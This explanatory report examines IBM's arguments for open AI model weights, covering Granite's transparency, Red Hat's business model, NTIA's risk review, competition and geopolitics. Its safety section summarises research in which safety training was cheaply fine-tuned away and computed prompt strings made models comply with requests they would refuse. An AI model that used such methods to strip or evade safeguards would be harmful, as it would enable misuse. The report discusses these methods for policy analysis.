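# IBM's positions on open-source AI and open model weights

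## Open weights, open source and IBM's business in both

IBM, the American computing and consulting company, wants developers to be free to publish their AI models so that others can run, inspect and change them. It argues that open models make AI safer, keep the market competitive and serve American interests. It concludes that governments should regulate particular uses of AI and not require developers to get a licence before they build or release a model.

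IBM often argues for open AI by comparing it to Linux, the operating system that anyone may copy and modify and that now runs most of the world's servers. David Cox, the vice president for AI models at IBM Research, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that Linux had become a backbone of the digital economy and that open technologies would bring AI the same gains in security and innovation (Cox, 2025, *Testimony of Dr. David Cox*). IBM has an unusual stake in the comparison because it owns Red Hat, the best-known business built on Linux. How far the comparison holds depends on what a developer gives away when it publishes a model, which is less obvious than when it publishes a program.

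### What publishing the weights changes

A language model turns a prompt into a reply by running it through billions of numerical values called weights. Software, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. It feeds the model text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual one, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of word fragments. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and some fairly standard code can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file private and lets customers send prompts to the model over the internet. An open-weight model has a file that the public can download.

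The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, studied the release of open model weights at the request of the White House. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), describes three consequences of publishing a model's weights.

Anyone can adapt a model whose weights are open. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of new data, takes far less money, skill and computing power than training from scratch. A hospital can fine-tune a model on medical notes, and a broadcaster can fine-tune one on a language the developer ignored. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests, and whoever does this can share the altered copy. NTIA noted that safeguards on closed models can be bypassed too, because users trick the models with clever prompts and some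 developers sell fine-tuning as a service. But the developer of a closed model has more places to put a safeguard.

The developer also cannot recall the weights after releasing them. It can delete the file from its own page and issue a better version, but people who saved copies can keep them. NTIA gave the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party that could stop the distribution.

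Finally, users can run the model on machines they control. A bank can then process customer records with it without sending them to the developer, but this also means the developer cannot see how anyone uses the model. A small model can run without outsiders noticing, while a very large one usually needs a commercial data centre, whose owner can respond to a takedown request.

IBM's safety argument and the objections to it both start from these facts.

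### Where IBM's Granite models fall

"Open source" means more than "open weights". In ordinary software, source code is the text that programmers write and edit, and a computer translates it into the program that runs. A file of weights is closer to the translated program. People can run it and even modify it, but it does not show how the model was made.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. It requires a developer to publish the weights, the code that processed the data and trained the model, and information about the training data. It does not treat training data as the equivalent of source code, so developers need not release all their training data. According to InfoQ (2024), the information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can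 build a substantially equivalent system". Some free-software advocates thought this too lenient, since nobody can check a model against data they cannot obtain. Even so, the definition excludes most models described as open. The Open Source Initiative says that even the phrase "open source weights" requires the data information and the code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition and found that none included the required information about the data.

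IBM uses the terms inconsistently. In *Open Source Wins*, Cox criticized "so-called open models" whose developers disclosed nothing about their training data and capped the revenue users could earn from them. This draws the line between open and closed roughly where the Open Source Initiative does. In his testimony, however, Cox used "open source AI" and "open models" interchangeably. The distinction matters because some of the benefits he listed, especially auditability, depend on documentation that weights alone don't provide.

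IBM publishes documentation for Granite, its own family of language models, and releases the models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may use, alter, redistribute and sell them, even inside a closed product, with no limit on revenue. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, a set of IBM's answers to a questionnaire from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, describes the training data in much more detail. IBM names its five largest public sources of data, including FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, two filtered collections of web pages. It also names the four firms that license data to it and the models that generated its synthetic data. It reports that the data totals 12 trillion tokens, or word fragments, that about 80 per cent of the documents other than computer code are in English, and that finance and business account for about 40 per cent of the whole.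 IBM says that it removes code without a permissive licence and pages from sites known for piracy, and that it does not train on what customers type into its products.

IBM does not release the data itself to the public, citing the licences on the material. Only Red Hat staff and an outside auditor have direct access to it. IBM does publish the names and locations of the public datasets, and a recipe for reproducing its filtered version of Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. It keeps other datasets, which it put together itself, private. The training code that IBM released is an open version of the code it uses, and the Stanford questionnaire did not require the two to match.

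So Granite goes well beyond open weights and comes close to open-source AI in the strict sense. It would fully qualify if a skilled outsider could build a substantially equivalent model without the private datasets, but nobody can be sure of that without trying.

### What the Transparency Index measures

IBM's preferred evidence on this point is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scoring of AI developers by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated thirteen companies on a hundred yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and labour that went into a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on how people use it and what the company does about misuse. IBM scored 95 for Granite 3.3, the highest mark in the index's three editions. Writer, an American firm that sells AI to businesses,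 came second with 72. The average was about 41, and Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI shared last place with 14. IBM had scored 64 the year before, but 55 of the hundred indicators were new in 2025, so its two scores are not directly comparable.

A company earns each point for publicly disclosing what it does, regardless of how good the practice is. IBM earned the point for payment terms on licensed data partly by stating that its contract with one supplier forbids it to reveal those terms. It earned the point for free researcher access by explaining that it has no process open to the general public. It also reported scores between 0.81 and 0.87 on a test of harmful outputs where higher is better, and would have earned the same credit for lower scores. Those results, and many of the computing and energy figures in IBM's answers, describe Granite 3.0, an earlier release than the one on the scorecard.

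The index measures transparency, which Wan and colleagues themselves distinguish from openness. Only one indicator covers whether the weights are public. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranks Writer second with a closed model, while Meta, whose Llama 4 anyone can download, scored 31, and the Chinese open-weight developers DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26. Open developers did better on average, but IBM and the Israeli firm AI21 Labs account for much of that difference. Cox therefore credited the index with something it does not measure when he told Congress in September 2025 that it ranked IBM's models "among the most open of any peer provider". The latest edition at the time had given IBM 64, against a top score of 85.

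Another reason to discount the margin a little is that seven companies, including IBM, wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, while the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. The self-reporting companies scored about twice as high, partly because they disclosed new information and partly because of which companies were willing to take part. Wan and colleagues found a smaller gap, 4.6 points against 3.5, on six indicators that a company can satisfy only by publishing information. IBM's result still stands, since it was the only one of the thirteen companies to release code for training and running its model, and the only one to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders can reproduce.

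### Selling what anyone may copy

IBM announced on 28 October 2018 that it would buy Red Hat for $190 a share in cash, or about $34 billion. It completed the purchase, the largest in its history, on 9 July 2019. IBM paid more than eleven times Red Hat's annual revenue, although Red Hat's main product consists almost entirely of software that its customers could get for free.

That product is Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Programmers at many companies, including Red Hat, write its components in public projects, which change constantly and not always on the same schedule. Red Hat picks a set of versions, tests them together, freezes them, and applies security fixes from newer versions to the frozen ones for about ten years. Makers of servers and business software then certify that their products work with it. A bank, for example, pays a yearly subscription for the fixes, the certification and support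 from engineers when a system fails. It could copy the same programs for free and assemble them itself, but it would need its own staff to do Red Hat's work, and no supplier would vouch for the result.

Red Hat sells AI in the same way. Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI, on sale since September 2024, bundles Granite models with tools for tuning and running them, all under one support contract. OpenShift AI does the equivalent for companies that run models across many machines. Red Hat's inference server is a supported edition of vLLM, a free program for serving models to large numbers of users. IBM's own brand is watsonx, a platform launched in 2023 for building AI applications, managing their data and monitoring the models in use. Watsonx offers Granite alongside other developers' models. IBM promises to defend customers who use Granite on watsonx against intellectual-property claims, but this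 protection doesn't cover people who use the free download.

IBM's disclosures can be seen as part of its product. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling to businesses are far more transparent than those selling to consumers. They suggest this is because a business that builds on a model takes on its risks, and so wants to know about its data and safeguards. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes a step toward providing that information, the release of Granite 4.0's model and dataset records in a machine-readable format, which lets customers automatically check a model against their own policies.

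Giving its models away also costs IBM little. IBM told Stanford CRFM that the 8-billion-weight Granite 3 model cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the main training run. (The Granite 3 models were too small to count as "dual-use foundation models" under the American executive order that first singled out that category in 2023, which set the threshold at tens of billions of weights.) IBM reported revenue of $67.5 billion for 2025, or more than $10 million every two hours. It also reported that its generative AI business had passed $12.5 billion since 2023, a running total that combines software sales with signed consulting contracts and is mostly consulting. A company that has spent billions on training a single model has to charge for it, but IBM can afford to give its models away because it earns its money from the related software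 and consulting. Critics infer that IBM's policy follows its commercial interest, a charge best considered alongside the company's claims about competition.

### The 2023 dispute over Red Hat's source code

The same business model is vulnerable because anyone may copy the product, so a rival can offer an exact copy and sell support for less, or give the copy away. In June 2023 Red Hat acted against such copying, and many Linux developers concluded that it had stopped behaving like an open-source company.

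Much of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, including the Linux kernel, is covered by the GNU General Public License. Anyone who distributes a program under that licence must offer its source code to the people who receive it, and may not restrict their right to pass it on. The licence does not require public release, but Red Hat published its source code anyway, and volunteers used it to build CentOS, a free near-duplicate of the paid product. Red Hat began sponsoring CentOS in 2014. In December 2020 it announced that it would phase out the duplicate in favour of CentOS Stream, a preview of the next version of the paid product. Two new projects, Rocky Linux and AlmaLinux, were started to replace the duplicate. On 21 June 2023, Red Hat said that CentOS Stream would be its only public source of code related to Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Customers and partners would get the exact source of the finished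 releases through a portal.

Critics objected mainly to the subscription contract. A customer who receives the source code has the right to republish it, but Red Hat reserves the right to end the subscription of a customer who does. Within days, Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces the General Public License, argued that customers formally keep this right but are punished for using it, and that Red Hat had long worked at the edge of what the licence permits. Oracle, which had an interest because it sells its own compatible Linux, suggested that IBM simply wanted fewer competitors.

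Mike McGrath, the Red Hat vice president responsible for the product's engineering, replied on 26 June. He wrote that Red Hat honours the licences and sends its improvements first to the public projects, where anyone can take them. He objected to those who rebuild the finished product without adding anything and then profit from work that Red Hat's subscribers pay for. He saw this as a threat to any company that tries to make money from open source.

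Red Hat has the stronger argument on the letter of the licence, because recipients get the source code the text entitles them to. Kuhn's point about the contract is harder to answer, since a freedom is worth less than the licence's drafters intended if a customer loses its supplier by using it. In practice the effect was limited. Rocky Linux found other lawful ways to get the code, AlmaLinux settled for being compatible instead of identical, and in August Oracle, SUSE and CIQ, the company behind Rocky Linux, formed an association to publish the source themselves.

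The episode is relevant to Granite because it shows that keeping past releases open is a separate commitment from opening future ones. Apache 2.0 gives IBM no way to take back a model it has released, but nothing obliges IBM to publish the next one or to describe its data as fully. Other developers have already become less open. Mistral's entry in the index was an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18.

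### Selling OpenAI's closed models

On 13 August 2026 IBM (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI. IBM's consulting arm will build OpenAI's closed models, including GPT-5.6, into the platform its consultants use with clients, along with the programming tool Codex and the office product ChatGPT Work. The consulting arm will also set up an OpenAI practice of thousands of consultants and engineers who hold OpenAI certifications, and the two companies will sell jointly to banks, governments, telecommunications firms and retailers. IBM had made a similar deal in October 2025, when it agreed to put Claude, the closed model of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, into its software.

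The deal fits IBM's business. Andy Baldwin, the head of IBM Consulting, said in IBM's announcement that "the challenge is not access to AI technologies" but fitting them securely into a large organisation. Red Hat's salesmen have said much the same about Linux for decades. IBM had joined OpenAI's cyber-defence programme in June, with a service that, according to IBM (2026), gives AI models read-only access to a client's code to look for weaknesses. Vietnam Investment Review's *IBM and OpenAI deploy frontier AI to counter machine speed cyber threats* reported that Project Lightwell, a $5 billion commitment by IBM and Red Hat to patch and maintain open-source software, will use OpenAI's tools, which run on closed models, for part of the work.

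Selling both open and proprietary models is also consistent with the position IBM presents to lawmakers, which is that the two should coexist. Cox asked Congress only that open models "not be disadvantaged relative to proprietary AI models", and he quoted with approval a line from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan that leaves the choice between open and closed to the developer.

The partnership is in tension with IBM's warning to customers. Cox wrote that nobody wants to be "stuck on a proprietary model that's behind an API" (one they can reach only through the developer's own connection) once it has become critical infrastructure. IBM's consultants will now install such models in their clients' finance, procurement and personnel departments.

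## IBM's claim that open models make AI safer

In February 2024 NTIA asked the public how the government should treat powerful open-weight models. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the agency asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and other software, how open weights might improve safety, and how long open models take to match closed ones. It also asked whether anyone could regain control of weights after their release, and how far open-source software is a useful guide to open-weight models.

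IBM submitted one of the 332 replies to NTIA's request for comment on open model weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* says IBM urged the agency to preserve the benefits of open innovation for safety, national competitiveness and transparency. The notes to NTIA's report quote IBM's more specific argument that AI safety can depend, "in some contexts", on letting many outsiders examine a model for vulnerabilities and undesirable behaviour, which they can do only poorly without the weights.

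A year later IBM dropped the qualification. In its *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), a response to the Trump administration's request for ideas for the plan, IBM wrote that openness "has always been a force for improving safety and security". It reasoned that when a developer publishes a model, more people examine it, so its biases and vulnerabilities are more likely to be found and fixed. Researchers can also use the weights to invent new protections. IBM saw no robust evidence that open weights add danger, so it asked policymakers not to favour closed models.

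### Inspecting and repairing a model

The claim about inspection comes from open-source software. When a program has a flaw, a programmer can find and correct the faulty lines, other programmers can check the correction, and users can install it. A model's weights are numbers, and researchers can rarely say what any one of them contributes to an answer. To find a fault, they mostly have to try prompts and study the results, as they would with a closed model. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the general point in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) that open-weight models bring some of the benefits of open-source software, but with important distinctions.

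Besides prompting a model, researchers who have its weights can measure what happens inside it, change parts of it, and calculate which inputs will make it misbehave. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to calculate strings of text that got the models to comply with requests they would normally refuse. The same strings worked on the closed models ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, as NTIA noted in the Federal Register. Open weights had exposed a weakness across the industry, which is consistent with IBM's argument. But open weights also let attackers develop an attack in private on an open model and then use it on a closed one.

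Repair is the weaker step. A developer can retrain a model and publish the new version, but retraining usually makes a fault rarer without proving that it has gone, and the correction reaches only people who want it. In its comment to NTIA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency distinguished harms that the organisation running the model doesn't want, such as a security hole in a power company's software, from harms that the user intends. Developers can reduce the first kind by building in protections, and the agency thought responsibly developed open models would probably be less prone to harm, on the whole, than models the public cannot audit. But a fraudster who uses a model to write scam messages intends the harm, and has no reason to replace an old version with a safer one.

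Users who want a fix may still have to wait, because openness lets people look for flaws but does not pay them to. The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL, a free program that much of the web used for encryption, for two years before researchers disclosed it in April 2014. OpenSSL's small team had little money, and IBM was among the companies that then agreed to fund such projects. Project Lightwell, IBM and Red Hat's $5 billion maintenance programme, responds to the same problem. IBM would not spend that much on fixing flaws if it believed that publishing code was enough to get them fixed. Lightwell does support IBM's claim in one respect, since outsiders could not repair the software if its code were secret. But the model that examines the code need not be open, as Lightwell's use of OpenAI's tools shows.

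### Research that needs the weights

In its filing, IBM gives one example of safety research that open weights made possible, a technique called self-destructing models. It addresses how easily fine-tuning strips a model's safeguards. NTIA cited an experiment in which Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 without harming its performance.

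Peter Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, tried to build a model that resists such changes. To simulate an attacker, their training software fine-tunes a copy of the model for a forbidden task, measures how well that worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attempt will work less well. It also trains the model to stay good at a permitted task. The researchers tested this on a BERT-style language model using short biographies. The forbidden task was to identify a person's gender, and the permitted task was to identify their profession. The method largely prevented the model from learning to identify gender, and it did not harm the model's performance at identifying professions.

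IBM told the government that this technique reduces the risk of misuse, and that the work was possible only because the researchers had the weights of "cutting-edge models". But Google had released BERT in 2018, four years earlier, and the researchers themselves called their experiment small-scale. Hiding gender in biographies is also very different from stopping someone from retraining a large modern model to help build a weapon. The example is somewhat circular too, because a developer would apply the technique before publishing a model, when it has the weights anyway, and would need it much less if it kept them private.

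IBM could have cited a better example, a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues of how language models memorise their training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, pointed NTIA to the study. Carlini's team, which included researchers at Google, wrote that the work would have been impossible without EleutherAI's open models and the dataset used to train them. Because the team needed the data as well as the weights, the study supports open-source AI in the strict sense more than open weights alone.

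Developers can also let researchers study a model without releasing its weights to everyone. The research organisation RAND told NTIA that this approach, called structured access, keeps many of the benefits of open weights and reduces some of the risks. It is a good answer to much of IBM's case, although the developer still decides who can study the model and how closely.

Since IBM's filing, researchers have made more progress on safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They aimed to keep the models from learning dangerous material, whereas ordinary safety training only teaches a model to withhold it. The filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and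 the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

An attacker with better data might also teach a filtered model what its developer left out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave NTIA the example of Evo, an open model trained on DNA. Someone fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans less than a month after the model's release. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final" once the weights are public.

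### How much risk open weights add

IBM's claim that the danger is unproven concerns marginal risk, which NTIA defined as the risk that open weights add to what closed models and other technology, such as search engines, already pose. If a criminal could get the same help from a closed model or a library, restricting the open model would achieve little. NTIA also subtracted the risk from open models already in circulation, because nobody can withdraw them. It added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe.

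IBM says the risks of open weights are "not well defined or backed by robust, transparent scientific evidence". Its main evidence was a RAND study, which it took to show that leading AI models gave bad actors no more help with biological weapons than simple Google searches. For that study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Christopher Mouton and colleagues asked small teams to play terrorists planning an attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name. Experts judged how viable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the teams with a model and those without.

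IBM read too much into this. With so few teams, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. They tested models from 2023 and warned that later ones might be more useful. They also did not set out to compare open models with closed ones. The study does suggest that language models in general were of little use to such planners at the time, which helps IBM's case.

NTIA took a similar view of the models it knew in 2024. It found that none, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and that the added risk of cyberattacks was unclear. There was already strong evidence of another harm, as people were using open image models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Those models were much smaller than the executive order's minimum size for a dual-use model. NTIA cited work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues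 explaining why open models increase the risk of such images of adults in particular. IBM cited NTIA's report to support its position but did not mention this.

Closed developers can also stop some misuse that open developers never see. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that it could not have done this if the weights had been public. OpenAI had a commercial reason to say so, but it is hard to see how a developer could cut off people running a downloaded copy.

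IBM's use of NTIA's conclusion also needs correcting. IBM quoted the agency as finding that "government should not restrict the availability of open model weights". NTIA's report qualified that recommendation with the words "at this time". The agency found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and it could not say whether open models did more good than harm overall. IBM nevertheless said that the report affirmed the "safety" of open AI. Axios' *Biden admin embraces open source models* (2024) gave a fuller account, reporting that the agency opposed restrictions but also wanted the government to monitor the risks and limit availability "if warranted".

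NTIA gave an illustrative example of how officials might decide on a restriction. They would track how much scientific training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person can buy the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it using supplies that the law does not control, officials should consider restricting either the materials or certain classes of models. IBM's summary does not mention that NTIA considered any such restriction.

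The agency also saw that evidence of danger that would justify withholding a model's weights might appear only after their release, because researchers mostly study models already released. IBM treats the lack of evidence as a reason not to restrict open models, but evidence would also be lacking just before the release of the first truly dangerous open model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

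NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning. If a closed model develops a dangerous ability, open models will probably follow, and the government can prepare in the meantime. The agency called this interval the "policymaking runway". Most of those who gave the agency estimates in 2024 put the lag for recent models between six months and a year and a half. Withers thought growing costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag.

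The delay has become shorter instead. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer delay in cybersecurity. NTIA itself took five months to get from its request for comments to its report, so three months is not much time for a government to notice a danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

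Closed models have also become more capable than those RAND tested. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a comparable precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company said it had proof of the danger. Both relied partly on monitoring what users asked, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

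Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could be made. Eric Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it for biology and hacking, and reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that it still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its threshold for high risk. The fine-tuned model was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. These results favoured release, and were the sort of evidence that IBM had found missing.

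However, this result covers only one model at one date. Raschka estimates that the best open model of December 2026 performs about as well as the closed models of September 2026, which are more than a year newer than o3. So IBM's premise about marginal risk was reasonable for the biological risks of the models available when IBM wrote, but developers or governments would have to keep testing new models to know whether the premise still holds.

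### Open models as a defence

More capable open models help defenders as well as attackers. A model that can find a security hole can help the owner of the software close it. NTIA noted that defenders benefit from running a model privately and adapting it to the systems they protect. To rehearse an attack realistically, defenders also need models as capable as the ones their opponents use. The agency cautioned, though, that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally, which limits how much open weights contribute.

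In 2026, Hugging Face, a main site for sharing open models, reported using an open model to defend itself when closed ones were restricted. The company has an interest in promoting open models, and one incident cannot settle whether they help defenders more than attackers. But it supports IBM on a point that critics of open weights tend to neglect, which is that a developer who can cut off an attacker's access to a closed model can also cut off a defender's. A defender who has already downloaded a capable model does not need the developer's permission to use it.

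## IBM's claim that open models protect competition and American leadership

A business that has downloaded a model doesn't need the developer's permission to use it, and the developer cannot raise its price. In its February 2025 filing on the AI Action Plan, IBM based two arguments on this independence. The economic argument is that shared weights let more companies compete. The geopolitical argument is that a country gains influence when the rest of the world builds on its open models. These arguments are distinct, since a company in Ohio that saves money by using a Chinese model supports the first but undermines the second.

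### Who can enter the market

IBM told the Trump administration that companies should compete on how well they adapt and apply AI, "not on how efficiently they can hoard". A firm that starts from published weights avoids the cost of training a model from scratch and can spend the money on its product, such as a tool that reads insurance claims. IBM argued that if the government gave up on open models in the name of safety, only a "select few firms" would keep the benefits.

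The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023, made a similar case in its comment on the same plan two weeks after IBM's filing (AI Alliance, 2025). Citing a Bloomberg opinion column, it added that free models probably push sellers of closed models to lower their prices and "compete against free".

Better evidence has appeared since. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reported that, according to speakers at a conference, open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI were helping business customers control their costs. The technology analyst Nick Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argued that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price". A customer who could plausibly switch to a free model can get a discount without switching. The closed developers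 are not close to failing, though. Patience reported that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 per cent on the previous quarter.

IBM's argument is strongest for companies that build products on top of models. Free models may make it harder for a start-up to enter the market by selling its own model, because it has to recover its training costs.

### What a firm would save and what it would give up

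Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, has put numbers on the saving. According to *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, he said that open-weight models perform about 90 per cent as well as the most advanced models and cost 10 to 25 per cent as much per token. He asked why anyone would pay ten times more. (At the upper end of his range, it is four times more.)

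By Krishna's figures, a company that spends $1 million a year on tokens from a leading closed model would pay between $100,000 and $250,000 for the same number of tokens from an open model, saving at least $750,000.

What the company would give up depends on what "90 per cent" means in its line of work. Suppose the closed model charges $1 a task, and the open model completes nine of every ten tasks that the closed one does. The company saves between $7.50 and $9 on ten tasks, but an employee has to do the tenth. An employee who costs $45 an hour would use up that saving in 10 to 12 minutes. The open model is clearly the better buy if it drafts routine emails that take a minute to fix, and probably the worse one if the tenth task is an error in the accounts that takes an afternoon to find.

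IBM has published the same caveat on its website. In *The Price of AI Is Not the Cost of AI*, Matt Bellio (2026) wrote that a cheaper model does not automatically make the work cheaper, since the savings disappear if the model needs extra corrections. A coding assistant that fails a test will search for more information and try again, and the customer pays for each attempt, so the total bill can be high even when the price per token is low.

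*IBM CEO*, Krishna's November article for Fortune (2026), gave a more concrete example, in which the difference in quality was much larger than 10 per cent. IBM used an open-weight model to run 3,000 AI agents at once. One of their tasks was to design hardware for quantum error correction, which keeps a quantum computer's calculations reliable. The open model achieved a 52-fold speedup for $26, while a leading closed model achieved a 204-fold speedup for $299, even after discounts for data it had already read. The open model delivered about a quarter of the speedup for about 9 per cent of the price.

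Krishna concluded that a company should use the $26 open model to explore hundreds of early candidates and the $299 closed model to finalise the chip. Exploring a hundred candidates would cost $2,600 with the open model and $29,900 with the closed one, so using the closed model only for the final design would save about $27,000. The risk is that the weaker open model makes the best candidate look poor and the engineers drop it. For the final design, the $273 difference is trivial next to the cost of making a chip.

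Krishna also argued that a closed developer can withdraw a discount, while a company that runs an open model efficiently on its own machines keeps the saving. This is the independence argument again. It doesn't depend on the open model being as good as a closed one, but the company must own or rent machines to run it. In a mid-2026 interview for Masters of Scale's *IBM’s $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, Krishna said that the hourly price of AI chips, which are also used to run open models, had doubled in six months.

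### Why 80 per cent of tokens is not 80 per cent of revenue

In November 2026 Krishna forecast that open-weight models would process 80 per cent of all tokens within three to five years, and he seemed to lean towards three. He made the forecast in an interview with the Indian broadcaster NDTV, according to EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026), which notes that the figure refers to usage, not revenue.

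At Krishna's own prices, open models could process 80 per cent of tokens but account for only 29 to 50 per cent of spending. If customers use 100 tokens, 80 from open models and 20 from closed ones, and a closed token costs one cent, the closed tokens bring in 20 cents. The open tokens, at 10 to 25 per cent of that price, bring in 8 to 20 cents. The open models' developers might receive little of that money, because customers would pay whichever company ran the model, and a bank that ran one on its own computers would pay no per-token fee.

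So closed developers could lose most of the volume and still earn most of the money if they kept the work that customers will pay extra for. The forecast also assumes that habits will change rapidly. In the Masters of Scale interview, Krishna said there was very little demand at the time for smaller models or for models run on companies' own premises. He compared current practice to taking the children to school in an 18-wheel lorry.

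### Whether open weights spread power

Publishing a model's weights does not give other companies the vast computing capacity needed to train the next one. IBM implicitly conceded this when it asked the government for a national computing strategy and for money for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. Shared computing would be less urgent if publishing weights were enough to make the market competitive.

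Krishna told Masters of Scale that about a dozen foundation models were competing around the world and that there was probably room for three or four. He also expects the models to become commodities, meaning that customers will be able to switch between them at very little cost. The two predictions are compatible, but most people who hear that open AI will prevent concentration don't picture a market with three or four suppliers. Much would depend on whether any of the remaining suppliers published its model's weights.

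Meta's releases show how much this depends on a few companies' decisions. Patience reported that in October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed model that competes with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days later it gave away Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights and which Meta called the most capable American open-weight model to date. Muse Spark Open runs on two Mac Studios, which are high-end Apple desktops, so a small firm can use it without renting space in a data centre. But that firm has no say in whether Meta publishes a successor, and Patience noted that Meta makes no money directly from either model.

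Open weights therefore spread the power to use AI much more than the power to decide which models exist. Being able to use the models is still valuable, though a company will gradually fall behind if its supplier stops publishing new ones.

### Open models as diplomacy

IBM discussed foreign policy at greater length in its filing. It described technology as the third leg of American diplomacy, alongside trade and military cooperation, and asked for a formal "AI Diplomacy" strategy to spread American open-source AI abroad, led by the State Department's special envoy for critical and emerging technologies. It also quoted Senator Todd Young, who had suggested a programme for exporting American technology, with incentives and expectations attached, modelled on the US programme for selling weapons to allies.

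IBM reasoned that the more developers build on American open models, the more "the geopolitical concentration of technological power" will lie within America's sphere of influence. This diplomatic argument assumes that openness concentrates power, although a page earlier IBM complained about hoarding, and its economic argument is that openness disperses power. Both can be true if power spreads among companies while the companies come to depend on one country's technology. Engineers in Jakarta or Nairobi who learn on an American model may well later choose American tools and follow American technical standards.

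That sort of influence is softer than IBM's language suggests. The United States can refuse to sell a country fighter jets or spare parts, and an American company can cut off a foreign customer's access to a closed model, but neither can switch off a copy of an open model that someone has already downloaded. This is part of why a foreign government would want an open model, and why the model gives Washington little leverage over that government. IBM offered no example of a country that had changed its policies because its developers used American open software.

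### China's lead in open models

If IBM is right that open models bring influence, much of that influence is now going to China. EconoTimes reported that Krishna put China's lead in open-weight models at about six months but said the United States led in frontier science and very large models. Sebastian Raschka's benchmark calculation implies a lead of about three months. It puts Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, about three months further behind the closed leaders than Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

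IBM and its allies take this as a reason to publish more American models. They argue that developers who want open weights will use the best ones they can find, and would use China's if the United States restricted its own. The argument is partly persuasive, because an American restriction would not remove Kimi from anyone's computer and would weaken the alternatives to it.

The same facts can also support the opposite conclusion. A Chinese company can download an American open model, study it and build on it for free. The United States also leads where its companies mostly keep their weights private, which is consistent with the idea that secrecy protects a lead. This is weak evidence, because American companies also have more money and more chips. China's lead in open models does not show that American openness caused that lead, because Chinese developers publish models they trained themselves.

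TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that in July 2026 the White House accused China of large-scale theft from American companies, including Anthropic, to build its open-weight models, and that the US government accused Moonshot AI of stealing intellectual property. If the accusation is correct, rivals can also benefit from closed models such as Anthropic's, though with more effort than open models require.

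The nationality of a model matters less to a business customer. An American company can run a Chinese model on its own machines, save money and keep its data in-house. A ban on Chinese open models might help American leadership, but it would deprive American companies of the strongest free competitor to closed models. IBM's arguments about competition and American leadership would then conflict.

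### The July 2026 letter

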